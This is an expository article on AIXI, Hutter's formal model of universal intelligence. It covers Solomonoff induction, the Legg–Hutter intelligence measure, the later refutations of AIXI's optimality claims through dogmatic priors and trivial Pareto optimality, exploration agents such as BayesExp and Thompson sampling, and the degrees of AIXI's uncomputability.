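# AIXI: what a formal model of universal intelligence clarified and where it misled

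## What AIXI is and what it assumes

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that, given unlimited computation, learns and plans as well as possible in any world that a computer program could simulate. Marcus Hutter proposed it in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000) as a formal answer to an old problem in artificial intelligence, which is that the designers of a general-purpose system do not know what surroundings it will meet or what goals it will have to serve. AIXI combines two older theories. Sequential decision theory, which Richard Bellman developed in the 1950s, gives the best course of action for an agent that knows how its surroundings behave. Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, published in 1964, covers prediction when that behavior is unknown.

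No program can compute AIXI's actions exactly, so its uses are theoretical. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) still treat AIXI as the upper limit of machine intelligence in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored. They acknowledge a significant gap between the theory and current practice.

Nobody can run AIXI, but Hutter (2003) offered it in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* as a way to state precisely what problem artificial intelligence has to solve. He argued that lack of computing power was only half of the trouble. An unlimited computer would make perfect chess trivial, because the rules already fix what counts as a good move. That wouldn't be enough for driving a car or surviving in nature, because nobody has written down precisely what the problem is.

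### The interaction loop

The model consists of an agent and an environment, which is everything outside the agent. The two take turns. At step $k$ the agent performs an action $a_k$, and the environment responds with a percept, which consists of an observation $o_k$, such as a camera image, and a numerical reward $r_k$. Rewards can be rare. For example, a chess-playing agent might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 on every move before the end. The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every possible history.

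Hutter models the agent's policy and the environment as two Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that Alan Turing described in 1936. Two shared tapes connect the machines, one for actions and one for percepts. Each machine also has a work tape for intermediate calculations, which the other machine cannot access.

In AIXI, an environment is a program that receives actions and returns percepts. The only restriction is that a percept cannot depend on future actions. The environment can therefore change its rules halfway through, react to something the agent did a million steps earlier, or contain other creatures, as long as a program can simulate them. Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that trains systems on rewards, assumes instead that a compact current state determines the probabilities of what comes next. AIXI uses the entire history as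 its state, so no state occurs twice.

### Solomonoff induction

Suppose the agent only watches a string of zeros and ones and has to give a probability for the next symbol. Solomonoff's method uses every program that could have produced the string and gives shorter programs more weight.

The weights come from a thought experiment. Take a universal Turing machine, meaning one that can run any program, and feed it a program written by tossing a fair coin. A particular program of $\ell$ bits turns up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves its chances. The probability of a string $x$ is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with $x$:

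$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the universal machine, $p$ ranges over programs, $\ell(p)$ is the length of $p$ in bits, and the star means that anything may follow $x$. Strictly, the sum includes only minimal programs, which have no superfluous bits at the end. The predicted probability that the next symbol after $x$ is 1 is $M(x1)/M(x)$.

After twenty alternating digits (0101 and so on), the sum includes only programs whose output begins with those digits. One of them alternates forever. Others alternate for exactly twenty digits and then change, but they need extra bits to specify when and how, so they carry less weight. The prediction therefore strongly favours more alternation. This method combines a quantitative form of Occam's razor with Epicurus's advice to keep every explanation that fits the facts.

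The Kolmogorov complexity of $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints $x$. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so $M(x)$ is roughly $2^{-K(x)}$. The same idea applied to hypotheses gives the Solomonoff prior, in which a hypothesis's starting probability halves with each extra bit in its shortest program.

Solomonoff proved in 1978 that the method succeeds whenever the data come from some computable probability distribution $\mu$, even if the predictor doesn't know which one. For an infinite binary sequence, the expected squared differences between the predicted and true probabilities add up to at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$ plus a constant. If the source takes 1,000 bits to describe, this bound is about 347 plus the constant. Because the sum is finite, its terms must shrink towards zero, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities.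 But the theorem covers only passive prediction, where the forecasts have no influence on the sequence.

### Planning to a horizon, and the equation

An agent's actions influence its environment. If the agent knew the environment's probabilities, it could choose well by reasoning backwards from the last step it cares about, called the horizon, $m$. At step $m$ it would pick the action with the highest expected reward. At step $m-1$ it would pick the action with the highest expected total of the immediate reward and the best it could then do at step $m$. It would continue this way back to the present. Computer scientists call this procedure expectimax, because it alternates between taking expectations over percepts and maxima over actions. It alternates because the agent will see each percept before choosing its next action, so it need not commit now to a fixed list of moves.

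All of this was standard decision theory, as Hutter readily said. His own step was to take the known environment out of the calculation and put in a weighted mixture of all the environments that a program can describe. Hutter (2009), in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence*, gives the result in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

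The formula is easiest to read from the right. Here $q$ is a program that describes a possible environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum includes only the programs that print exactly the percepts $o_1 r_1$ to $o_m r_m$ when $U$ runs them on the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. This sum, which is Solomonoff's $M$ with actions added, is therefore the total prior weight of the environments that would respond to those actions with those percepts.

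The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step $k$ up to the horizon $m$. To its left, each $\sum$ averages over the percepts that might arrive at one step, and each $\max$ selects the best action at one step, in the order the actions and percepts will occur. The $\arg\max$ at the front returns the best action rather than its value.

AIXI learns through the condition on $q$, without a separate learning rule. Steps 1 to $k-1$ have already happened, so any program that would have printed a different past contributes nothing to the sum, and only the remaining programs are used to predict the future. Bayes' rule would also divide by the total weight of these programs, but Hutter leaves this out because it would divide every action's score by the same number. Each $q$ is deterministic, but the sum also covers noisy environments, since a noisy environment is a mixture of deterministic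 ones. Hutter writes the whole mixture as $\xi$, the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI its name.

### An example with two hypotheses

An example with two environments instead of infinitely many illustrates the equation. The agent has two actions. "Left" always gives a reward of 0.5. "Right" always gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. The prior probability is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. The Solomonoff prior would assign these values if A and B were the only candidates and A's shortest program were two bits shorter than B's.

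An agent that always goes left collects $0.5m$ over $m$ steps. An agent that always goes right expects only $0.2m$. The interesting policy is to go right once and then act on the result. With probability 0.2 the agent sees a 1, knows that it is in B, and goes right for the rest of its time, for a total of $m$. With probability 0.8 it sees a 0, knows that it is in A, and goes left for the remaining $m-1$ steps. The expected total is

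$$0.2\,m + 0.8 \times 0.5\,(m-1) = 0.6m - 0.4.$$

This exceeds $0.5m$ when $m$ is greater than 4. With three steps to go, trying "right" is worth 1.4 and staying left is worth 1.5, so the agent stays left. With ten steps to go, trying "right" is worth 5.6 and staying left is worth 5, so the agent explores immediately, since each step of delay lowers its expected reward by 0.1.

AIXI explores without an added reward for curiosity. It gathers information when doing so would increase its expected reward, and stops when it would not. Genewein and colleagues count this implicit handling of the trade-off between exploring and exploiting among AIXI's attractions.

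If B has prior probability $p$, trying "right" is worthwhile when $m$ exceeds $(1-p)/p$, the odds against B. If B's program is $d$ bits longer than A's, those odds are $2^d$ to 1, so the threshold is 4 steps for a two-bit difference and 1,024 steps for a ten-bit difference.

The example also lets the agent recover from a mistake. A failed experiment loses it half a point, and "left" is still available afterwards. By contrast, in Hutter's "HeavenHell" example the first action determines all later rewards. One choice brings a reward of 1 at every step from then on, the other brings 0 forever, and the two possible environments differ in which choice is which. An agent that hasn't been told which environment it is in will get 0 forever in one of them, whatever policy it follows. It can't learn to avoid this, because its first evidence comes after the irreversible choice.

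### What Hutter claimed in 2000

In his abstract, Hutter promised strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". In the body of the report, he stated the main claim as an expectation, writing, "we expect AIξ to be universally optimal." He calls a model universal if it makes no assumption about which environment is the true one and can solve any solvable problem and learn any learnable task. A universal model is universally optimal if no program can solve or learn significantly faster, measured in interaction steps.

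His grounds were an analogy with prediction. The mixture $\xi$ converges to the true environment's probabilities. An agent that knows those probabilities acts optimally by construction. So an agent that plans with $\xi$ ought to end up acting like one that knows the truth, and Hutter saw no reason to think that any rival would get there sooner. He also defined an ordering of policies by intelligence, according to the reward they can expect under the mixture, and AIXI comes out on top of that ordering by definition. (A numerical measure of universal intelligence later grew out of the same idea.)

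Hutter knew that this was not a proof, and he wrote of performance guarantees for acting agents that "we cannot have a proof if we don't know what to prove". HeavenHell was one obstacle. Another was that the convergence result covers only the actions the agent actually takes, while choosing well also requires accurate beliefs about the actions it doesn't take. The two-hypothesis example has this problem if the agent has a moving horizon and looks only three steps ahead at every step. The agent goes left now, and it goes left at every later step for the same reason. Its belief about "right" stays at 0.2 forever, even though its predictions about "left" are perfect.

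In the abstract of the same report, Hutter conceded that the model's major drawback is that it is uncomputable. The equation sums over infinitely many programs. Some of them run forever without printing the next percept, and there is no general method for telling which. Hutter argued that even an uncomputable formal theory "is often a great step toward solving a problem", and that his had reduced artificial intelligence to computational questions. The report also contained a bounded variant that a computer could run in principle, though its computation time doubles with every extra bit of program length allowed.

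The optimality claim has since become more modest. In 2009 Hutter wrote that a convincing notion of optimality was still lacking. Genewein and colleagues argue that no other agent earns more reward than AIXI on average across environments weighted by the Solomonoff prior, although AIXI does not earn the most in every environment. Their claim about the average is true, but it nearly restates the definition of AIXI.

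### What the definition assumes

Five assumptions enter with the definition.

One assumption is Cartesian separation, which means that the agent's thinking happens outside the environment and touches it only through actions and percepts. The name alludes to René Descartes, who held that mind and body are distinct substances. In the formalism, the program $q$ that describes the environment cannot overwrite the agent's work tape, slow down its calculations or switch it off. It can only send different percepts. An actual computer has no such protection. Critics illustrate the difference with the anvil argument, in which an agent of this kind fails to see why it should not drop an anvil on its own hardware. Hutter describes AIXI as "embedded in an arbitrary unknown environment", but he means only that it interacts with one. AIXI is not embedded in the stricter sense that later became usual, in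 which an agent is a physical part of the world it reasons about.

The definition also assumes a reward channel. The number $r_k$ arrives as part of the percept, and the agent's only goal is to maximize the sum of these numbers. Hutter set it up this way because people will be part of the agent's environment and want to be the ones who dictate what is good and what is wrong. But the equation doesn't refer to what the number is supposed to measure, so a point for winning at chess counts the same as a point that arrives for some other reason.

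AIXI also assumes unlimited computation. It has to evaluate an infinite sum, and its thinking takes up no time in the environment. The agent and the environment take turns, so the environment waits for as long as the agent needs, and the agent never misses an opportunity by deliberating.

The definition also requires a fixed reference machine, the $U$ in the equation, because a program's length depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can imitate any other using an interpreter of fixed size, so program lengths on two machines differ by at most a constant. Hutter in 2000 counted the choice of machine among the "unimportant details". This is reasonable for prediction, where the constant adds a finite amount to a finite error bound, but less reassuring for action. In the two-hypothesis example, switching to a machine that lengthened B's program by eight bits relative to A's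 would raise the threshold for exploring from 4 steps to 1,024, and the agent has to choose before any data can correct the effect of the switch. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the issue may be a practical problem as well as a theoretical one.

Finally, the definition leaves no room for another agent as powerful as AIXI. The hypothesis class, the set of environments to which the agent gives nonzero probability, contains only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable. The class therefore excludes any world that contains a second AIXI or AIXI's own workings. This obstacle is distinct from Cartesian separation. Some program $q$ could contain a copy of a computable agent, but if the formalism still kept that agent's thinking on a private tape, the agent would only observe its copy from outside.

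Two other choices are explicit. Someone has to pick the horizon, which Hutter called the model's "only significant arbitrariness". The model also assumes that the world is computable. Most researchers accept this about physics, though the physicist Roger Penrose does not.

### Four tests for a formal model

Because AIXI is defined exactly, people have been able to draw definite conclusions about what such an agent would do, what it could never do and what would be best for it. Such a conclusion can expose a confusion in how people had thought about intelligent agents in general. It can also merely restate one of the five assumptions, in which case it may be false of any machine that someone could build. Four tests help to tell which happened in nine cases from AIXI's history, though a single case can do well on one test and badly on another. Together, the cases also help to show what a deliberately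 unrealistic model is good for.

1. Was the assumption needed to state the definition at all? If Hutter could have left it out at no cost, the fault lies in a particular choice and not in formalizing as such.
2. Did people see the flaw before the formalism existed, or through it? The formalism earns credit for a discovery only if the discovery depended on it.
3. Did anyone draw a wrong conclusion from the assumption? A falsehood that everybody flags and nobody relies on does little harm.
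4. Could the same tools repair it? Sometimes algorithmic probability and decision theory are enough to put back what the definition left out. Where they are not, the trouble goes deeper than one bad assumption, and a repair has to begin from a different idea of what an agent is.

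## Intelligence as a number, and the optimality claims that failed

In 2000, Hutter defined an ordering that ranked policies by expected reward but gave none of them a score. He and Shane Legg, who went on to co-found the AI company DeepMind, later turned this ordering into a single number. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed the number as a definition of intelligence for any machine, animal or person.

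They began by collecting earlier definitions, many of which were too vague to apply to a machine. The psychologist Lewis Terman had defined intelligence as the ability to carry on abstract thinking, which leaves abstract thinking undefined. Another old definition equated intelligence with knowledge, but by that definition a library would seem to be intelligent. IQ tests produce numbers, but an IQ compares one person with other people, and the performance of machines may differ by many orders of magnitude. In the test that Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a machine passes if human judges can't tell it from a person in a typed conversation. Legg and Hutter objected that this measures resemblance to humans. They cited a contest in which a judge mistook a person for a machine because the judge thought no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

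Legg and Hutter summarized in one sentence what many definitions of intelligence had in common: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." This leaves open which environments count, how much each of them counts, and whether quick success is worth more than slow success, but their formula specifies all three.

### The universal intelligence measure

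The universal intelligence of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $E$ is the set of computable environments whose total reward never exceeds 1, $K(\mu)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity of environment $\mu$, and $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of policy $\pi$ in $\mu$. The score is therefore the sum of the policy's expected rewards across all environments in $E$, weighted by the Solomonoff prior, and it lies between 0 and 1.

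Researchers usually keep an endless sum of rewards finite by discounting, so a reward counts for less the later it arrives. An agent that discounts by 5% per step hardly plans beyond 20 steps, and whatever the limit, some task requires planning further ahead. Capping the total reward instead lets each environment have its own schedule of rewards, so the measure needs no separate horizon.

Legg and Hutter checked that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess, gets a very low score because it can only play chess. If the shortest program for chess took 1,000 bits, even perfect play would add at most $2^{-1000}$ to the sum. A crude learner that keeps a table of which actions were rewarded after which observations scores higher, because it can exploit regularities in many short programs. It still fails in an environment that rewards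 an agent for doing the opposite of its last action. A learner that also remembers its previous actions succeeds there, so it ranks higher still.

These comparisons are theoretical. The measure is only asymptotically computable, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

The weights are harder to justify than the rest. There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter appealed to Occam's razor and pointed out that intelligence tests reward people for using it. Asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, an intelligent person says 10. The polynomial $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next, but nobody would call that the better answer. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports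 linking intelligence to performance in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a motivation for the formula.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples shows how much depends on the weights. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. After a few rounds, an intelligent player says yes every time. Unknown to the player, the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes in round 13. Legg and Hutter still count yes as the intelligent answer in that round, and consider a player who survives by saying no merely lucky. This seems right, but it follows from their measure only if the programs that contain the gun are longer than the programs that don't. On a reference machine where the programs with the gun were shorter, "no" would be the intelligent answer.

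Legg and Hutter knew that changing the reference machine could change which of two agents ranks higher. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. In the same list of properties, they described the measure as objective.

### What "optimal" meant

AIXI has the highest possible score on this measure. A policy's universal intelligence is its expected reward in the mixture $\xi$, so having the highest score is the same as being Bayes-optimal, or having the highest expected reward under AIXI's own prior. In the earlier example with ten steps to go, dividing the totals by ten gives a score of 0.5 for always going left and 0.56 for AIXI's policy of trying "right" once and then adapting.

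Two further claims seemed stronger. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and strictly better in at least one. In their 2007 paper, Legg and Hutter wrote that AIXI converges to optimal performance in any environment where a general agent can do so. They counted bandit problems, in which an agent chooses repeatedly among slot machines with unknown payouts, among these environments.

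The convergence claim was the most substantive, since it compares AIXI with an agent that knows the true environment. It was also the first to be challenged. A policy is asymptotically optimal if, over time, its expected future reward approaches the most that any policy could achieve from the same position. Leike and Hutter (2015) report in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that AIXI is not asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.

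AIXI falls short because exploring means giving up reward. Suppose "left" gives a reward of 0.5 and "right" has given 0 each time the agent tried it. Eventually the agent expects to lose more reward than it would gain by trying "right" again, so it stops. Some program gives exactly these rewards up to that point and then starts giving 1 for "right". In that environment, the agent keeps collecting 0.5 and never discovers that "right" has become better.

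### Every policy is Pareto optimal

Leike and Hutter showed that every policy, however foolish, is Pareto optimal. To see why, take any policy and suppose that a second policy does better in some environment and no worse in all the others. There must be a first history after which the two policies choose different actions. Now consider an environment that reproduces this history and then gives a reward of 1 at every later step if the next action is the one the first policy would take, and 0 at every later step otherwise. The second policy does worse in this environment, which contradicts the assumption that it does no worse anywhere.

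A program can compute this environment because it needs to store only one finite history and one action. So for any policy and any challenger, the class of all computable environments contains one that favors the policy. An agent that always goes right is therefore Pareto optimal, and so is one that bumps into the same wall forever. Shrinking the class doesn't help much, because these environments are very simple, with finitely many states.

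So Hutter's theorem of 2002 was correct, but it gave no reason to prefer AIXI to anything else.

### The dogmatic prior

In the same paper, Leike and Hutter proved a more troubling result, that a bad choice of reference machine can do lasting harm to AIXI's performance, though not to a passive predictor's. Their proof constructs what they call a dogmatic prior.

Choose any computable policy $\pi$, which will be the dogma, and a small number $\varepsilon$. Define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture $\xi$ while the agent follows $\pi$, and that pays 0 for ever once the agent deviates. The new prior is

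$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

This prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. It corresponds to a reference machine on which $\nu$ has a very short program and the programs for all other environments grow by a few bits.

While the agent obeys $\pi$, both parts of the prior assign the same probabilities to its percepts, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent remains about 99% confident in $\nu$. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible future is worth 1, deviating is worth at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. AIXI therefore obeys $\pi$ as long as it expects obeying to be worth more than $\varepsilon$, which here is 1% of the value of the best possible future.

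The two-hypothesis example needs only one more environment to behave like this. In environment H, "left" pays 0.5 as usual, but a single "right" brings a reward of 0 at every later step, whatever the agent does. Give H a prior probability of 0.5 and halve the others, so that A has 0.4 and B has 0.1. Always going left is still worth $0.5m$ over $m$ steps. Trying "right" once and then adapting is worth

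$$0.1\,m + 0.4 \times 0.5\,(m-1) + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.3m - 0.2.$$

This is below $0.5m$ for every $m$. Without H, the agent explored whenever it had more than 4 steps remaining, but with H it wouldn't explore even with a million. Choosing "left" never yields evidence against H, because it gives a reward of 0.5 in all three environments. If the true environment is B, the agent gets half of the available reward for its entire lifetime.

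A prior below 0.5 on H can be enough to rule out trying "right". If H has probability $h$ and A and B still split the rest four to one, trying "right" is worth $(1-h)(0.6m - 0.4)$. When $h$ is at least one sixth, trying "right" isn't worthwhile at any horizon.

Leike and Hutter list some consequences for standard tasks. With a suitable prior, AIXI will stay forever with any slot machine that pays something. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit, it can follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing at random. There are exceptions. An agent that cares only about the next reward is not deterred by H, because it ignores later rewards. A Bayesian agent converges to optimal behavior if its horizon keeps growing and it considers only the class of environments in which it can always recover from its mistakes.

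The 2007 claim was wrong because the theorem behind it covers only classes of environments in which a single policy can eventually do well everywhere. The class of all computable environments isn't one of them, since it contains Hutter's HeavenHell pair, and no policy can avoid ruin in both of those environments.

### Scores that depend on the machine

The dogmatic prior also undermines the intelligence measure, because the measure weights environments by a universal prior. In the three-environment example with ten steps, always going left scores 0.5 and trying "right" scores 0.28. Adding H gives the policy that never explores the higher intelligence score, although neither policy has changed.

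Leike and Hutter proved that any computable policy can score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some reference machine. On a suitable machine, even "do nothing" is almost the most intelligent policy. Conversely, AIXI can score close to zero. This happens if the measure gives 99.9% of the weight to an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while every policy that begins differently scores at least 0.999. AIXI has the top score only if it uses the same reference machine as the measure.

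Leike and Hutter also constructed a prior under which AIXI, given a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps, has no preferences. Each program on the new machine begins with $m$ arbitrary bits, which the machine uses to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. Averaged over all scramblings, every sequence of actions has the same expected reward, so every policy is optimal. They concede that this machine is unnatural, since even its shortest program is more than $m$ bits long.

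Forbidding such machines, the obvious response, requires a definition of a natural machine, and nobody has a satisfactory one. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to derive one from how easily universal machines can imitate each other, but found that the probability distribution he was looking for doesn't exist. Another idea is to allow only machines that can imitate some standard machine, and be imitated by it, with short interpreters. Leike and Hutter reply that somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

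Their figures also suggest that the limit would have to be very tight. Running ordinary programs on the dogmatic machine with $\varepsilon = 0.01$ takes an interpreter of about seven bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to include a description of the dogma, but a dogma such as "always go left" is very short.

### Is caution a defect?

Defenders of AIXI can accept all of these theorems and deny that they seriously weaken the case for it. They can argue that the reference machine naturally encodes some knowledge, since an idea can be simple in one language and complicated in another, and no prior represents pure ignorance. On their view, an agent with grounds to give H a probability of one half is correct to avoid the action "right", and most people would do the same. AIXI also still learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, and its mistaken beliefs about other actions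 can be corrected if somebody supplies the missing experience.

The reply works in environments A and B of the example. In B, one forced "right" brings a reward of 1, which rules out A and H. In A, the forced "right" brings 0, which rules out B, and the next "left" brings 0.5, which rules out H. But in H the forced "right" ruins the agent, so the teacher has to know in advance that "right" is safe, and that knowledge comes from outside the agent. Accepting this defense means giving up Hutter's claim in 2000 that a universal agent would make no assumption about which environment is the true one.

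### Adding exploration

Another response is to make the agent explore more than it would if it only maximized expected reward. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp (2013) usually acts as AIXI would. When the information it expects to gain by exploring exceeds a threshold, it ignores reward for a while and acts only to gain information. The threshold falls towards zero over time.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson introduced in 1933, is simpler. The agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if that environment were the true one. It does this for one effective horizon, the number of steps that contain nearly all of the discounted reward, and then draws again.

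Both methods are weakly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine. "Weakly" means that the shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero on average over time, though it may keep reappearing. Leike and Hutter surveyed optimality notions and found that weak asymptotic optimality is the only one that isn't trivial, impossible or dependent on the machine.

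The three-environment example shows how exploration can reduce expected reward. An agent that uses Thompson sampling has a one-in-ten chance of drawing B each time, so it eventually draws B and goes right. If B is the true environment, it collects 1 per step from then on. If A is true, it loses some reward and goes back to "left". If H is true, it gets 0 forever. Weighted by the prior, its long-run reward is $0.4 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.3$ per step, against 0.5 for an agent that never explores.

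Thompson sampling nevertheless counts as optimal in all three environments, while always going left doesn't, because it fails in B. The criterion compares the agent only with the best that is still possible. Once the agent is in H, the best possible reward is 0, so getting 0 counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter raise this objection themselves, and add that BayesExp has to take actions that, given its information, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

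The guarantee also implies little about short-run performance. In 2017, Aslanides, Leike and Hutter ran simplified versions of these agents in small mazes for *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The agent knew the layout of a 10-by-10 maze but not which tile contained a dispenser that gave 100 points three times out of four. Over 50 runs, Thompson sampling did worse than the plain Bayesian agent. It would pick a tile, walk there and wait, but if the tile was more than six steps away, it was too far for the planner to find a useful move. The gap narrowed when both agents had the same computing time per move and could plan ten steps ahead, since Thompson sampling plans for a single environment, which takes less computation. The mazes had no traps and the prior was uniform, so the experiment didn't test the problem that exploration is supposed to solve.

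In the same study, the plain Bayesian agent largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps, and in one larger maze it settled for a poor dispenser without finding the better one. How much it explored depended on the hypotheses it started with. An agent that was also unsure about the walls and the number of dispensers searched more of the maze.

Genewein and colleagues propose changing the prior instead. To remedy a bad choice of reference machine, they suggest collecting as much data as possible from sources of interest and training an approximate universal predictor on it. The data would then shape the prior in place of the reference machine. In the example, enough records of worlds in which unfamiliar actions are seldom ruinous could push the probability of H below one sixth, and the agent would explore if it had enough time left. This is a proposal rather than a result. It would also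 make the agent's prior a summary of one particular world, which may be a sensible goal but would leave the agent far from unbiased.

### Do these failures count against the formalism?

Proofs using only Hutter's own definitions refuted his strongest claims, and he co-authored the most damaging paper. This is a much better outcome than claims about ideal intelligence usually have. The claim that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible" would be nearly impossible to refute if "unbiased" had only its everyday meaning. But Hutter had defined the prior exactly, so he and Leike could prove in less than a page that it could keep an agent following almost any policy.

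They point out that the same construction works for Bayesian agents in general, provided that the environments can react to the agent's actions and the designer can set the prior freely. An agent that learns by acting, in a world where some mistakes are permanent, has to start with some opinion about which untried actions are dangerous, and it may never get the evidence to correct that opinion. Hutter had noticed the elements of this problem in 2000, but it took the theorems to show that his analogy with prediction fails. The formal model exposed this confusion about intelligent agents, and it would be hard to see how serious the confusion was without one.

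But the mathematics had also helped make the claims credible, and in this case people did draw wrong conclusions from the model. For thirteen years AIXI's admirers could cite a proof of Pareto optimality that would have applied equally well to an agent that does nothing. The 2007 paper credited AIXI with "many strong optimality properties", and few readers would have checked which class of environments each theorem covered.

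The repair is also incomplete. Algorithmic probability and decision theory were enough to produce agents that explore, but not to provide a standard for how much an agent should risk to learn. Leike and Hutter ended their paper by asking what would be a good optimality criterion for a generally intelligent agent.

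## Uncomputability and the attempts to approximate AIXI

Hutter acknowledged in 2000 that no program can evaluate AIXI's equation. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that no program can find the right action without evaluating the equation, either.

### Why no program can be AIXI

Suppose a program computed AIXI's policy. A second program could then use a copy of the first to run a hostile environment. This environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent does what AIXI would do, and a reward of 1 at every step once the agent has done anything else.

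In this environment AIXI follows its own policy, so it gets a reward of 0 forever. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions, so the reward it expects from its policy falls towards 0. But the hostile environment is computable, so it started with a positive prior weight, say one in a million. That weight never falls, because the environment's program has predicted every percept correctly. The expected reward for deviating is therefore always at least a millionth of the maximum future reward. Eventually AIXI expects less than this from its own policy, so it deviates, because by definition it takes the action with the highest expected reward. This means the first program wasn't computing AIXI's policy. The proof works for every reference machine.

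The theorem rules out a general method that takes any lifetime and produces the agent's best actions for it, but a program can still exist for one fixed lifetime. An agent that lives exactly ten steps faces finitely many histories, so a finite table can list its best action for each one, and some program prints that table.

AIXI is uncomputable because of its mixture over all programs, not because it plans ahead. Leike and Hutter showed that if the agent already knows its environment, and the environment is computable and never stops producing percepts, an ordinary program can plan to within any chosen margin of the optimum.

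### Degrees of uncomputability

Some uncomputable problems are harder than others. Logicians rank them in the arithmetical hierarchy by how many times their statements alternate between "there is" and "for every".

A program halts if there is a step at which it stops. Running the program can confirm that it halts, but not that it never will. A program prints percepts forever if, for every n, there is a step at which it prints the nth percept. Running the program can't confirm whether it will do this. Even an oracle for the halting problem, an imaginary device that always correctly answers whether a program halts, would settle only one percept at a time and leave infinitely many to check.

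Limit computable problems are just beyond the computable ones. A program can give provisional answers to them that eventually settle on the right one. For example, a procedure for deciding whether a program halts can start with the answer "no", run the program, and switch to "yes" if it halts. The answer changes at most once and is eventually right for every program, but someone who sees a "no" can't tell whether it is final. Computer scientists call this an anytime algorithm, because one can stop it at any time and take the current answer. Leike and Hutter argue that an idealized perfect agent must be limit computable to be useful in practical research, since an ordinary computer can't approximate anything above that level.

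Solomonoff's predictions meet this standard. Running more programs for longer can only add to the sum $M(x)$, so the estimates rise towards the true value. The prediction $M(x1)/M(x)$ is a ratio of two such sums, so its estimates may go up and down, but they also converge.

One complication in choosing actions is that two actions may have exactly the same value. Successive estimates might then keep switching which action is ahead, so the agent never settles on one. Leike and Hutter avoid this by accepting any policy whose expected reward is always within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, so the agent doesn't have to establish whether two values are exactly equal. The margin can also shrink to zero over time at any computable rate, so the agent gives up little reward.

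The other complication is that Hutter's formula for an infinite horizon counts rewards only in histories that continue forever. Some programs in the mixture stop printing percepts, so the formula depends on the harder of the two questions above. It can also rank actions strangely. For example, it ranks an action that brings a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever above one that brings a reward of 1, after which no percept ever arrives. Leike and Hutter's revised formula counts every reward received before the percepts stop, which reverses this ranking and makes the values limit computable.

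| Definition of AIXI | Exactly optimal policy | Policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite horizon, Hutter's formula | At most two levels above limit computable | At most one level above limit computable |
| Infinite horizon, revised formula | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |
| Finite lifetime | At most one level above limit computable | Limit computable |

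Leike and Hutter summarize their negative result as "AIXI is not limit computable". They proved this only for Hutter's infinite-horizon formula, and only on reference machines they constructed for the purpose. On those machines, the result also holds for policies within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. For the other two definitions, they proved that exact AIXI is uncomputable but did not rule out an anytime algorithm that converges to it.

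The exploring agents that other researchers proposed as improvements on AIXI also have limit-computable versions. Leike and Hutter's companion paper, *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), gives a limit-computable variant of BayesExp that is still weakly asymptotically optimal. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), also covers agents that seek information instead of reward. With a finite horizon, these agents have limit-computable versions within $\varepsilon$ of optimal.

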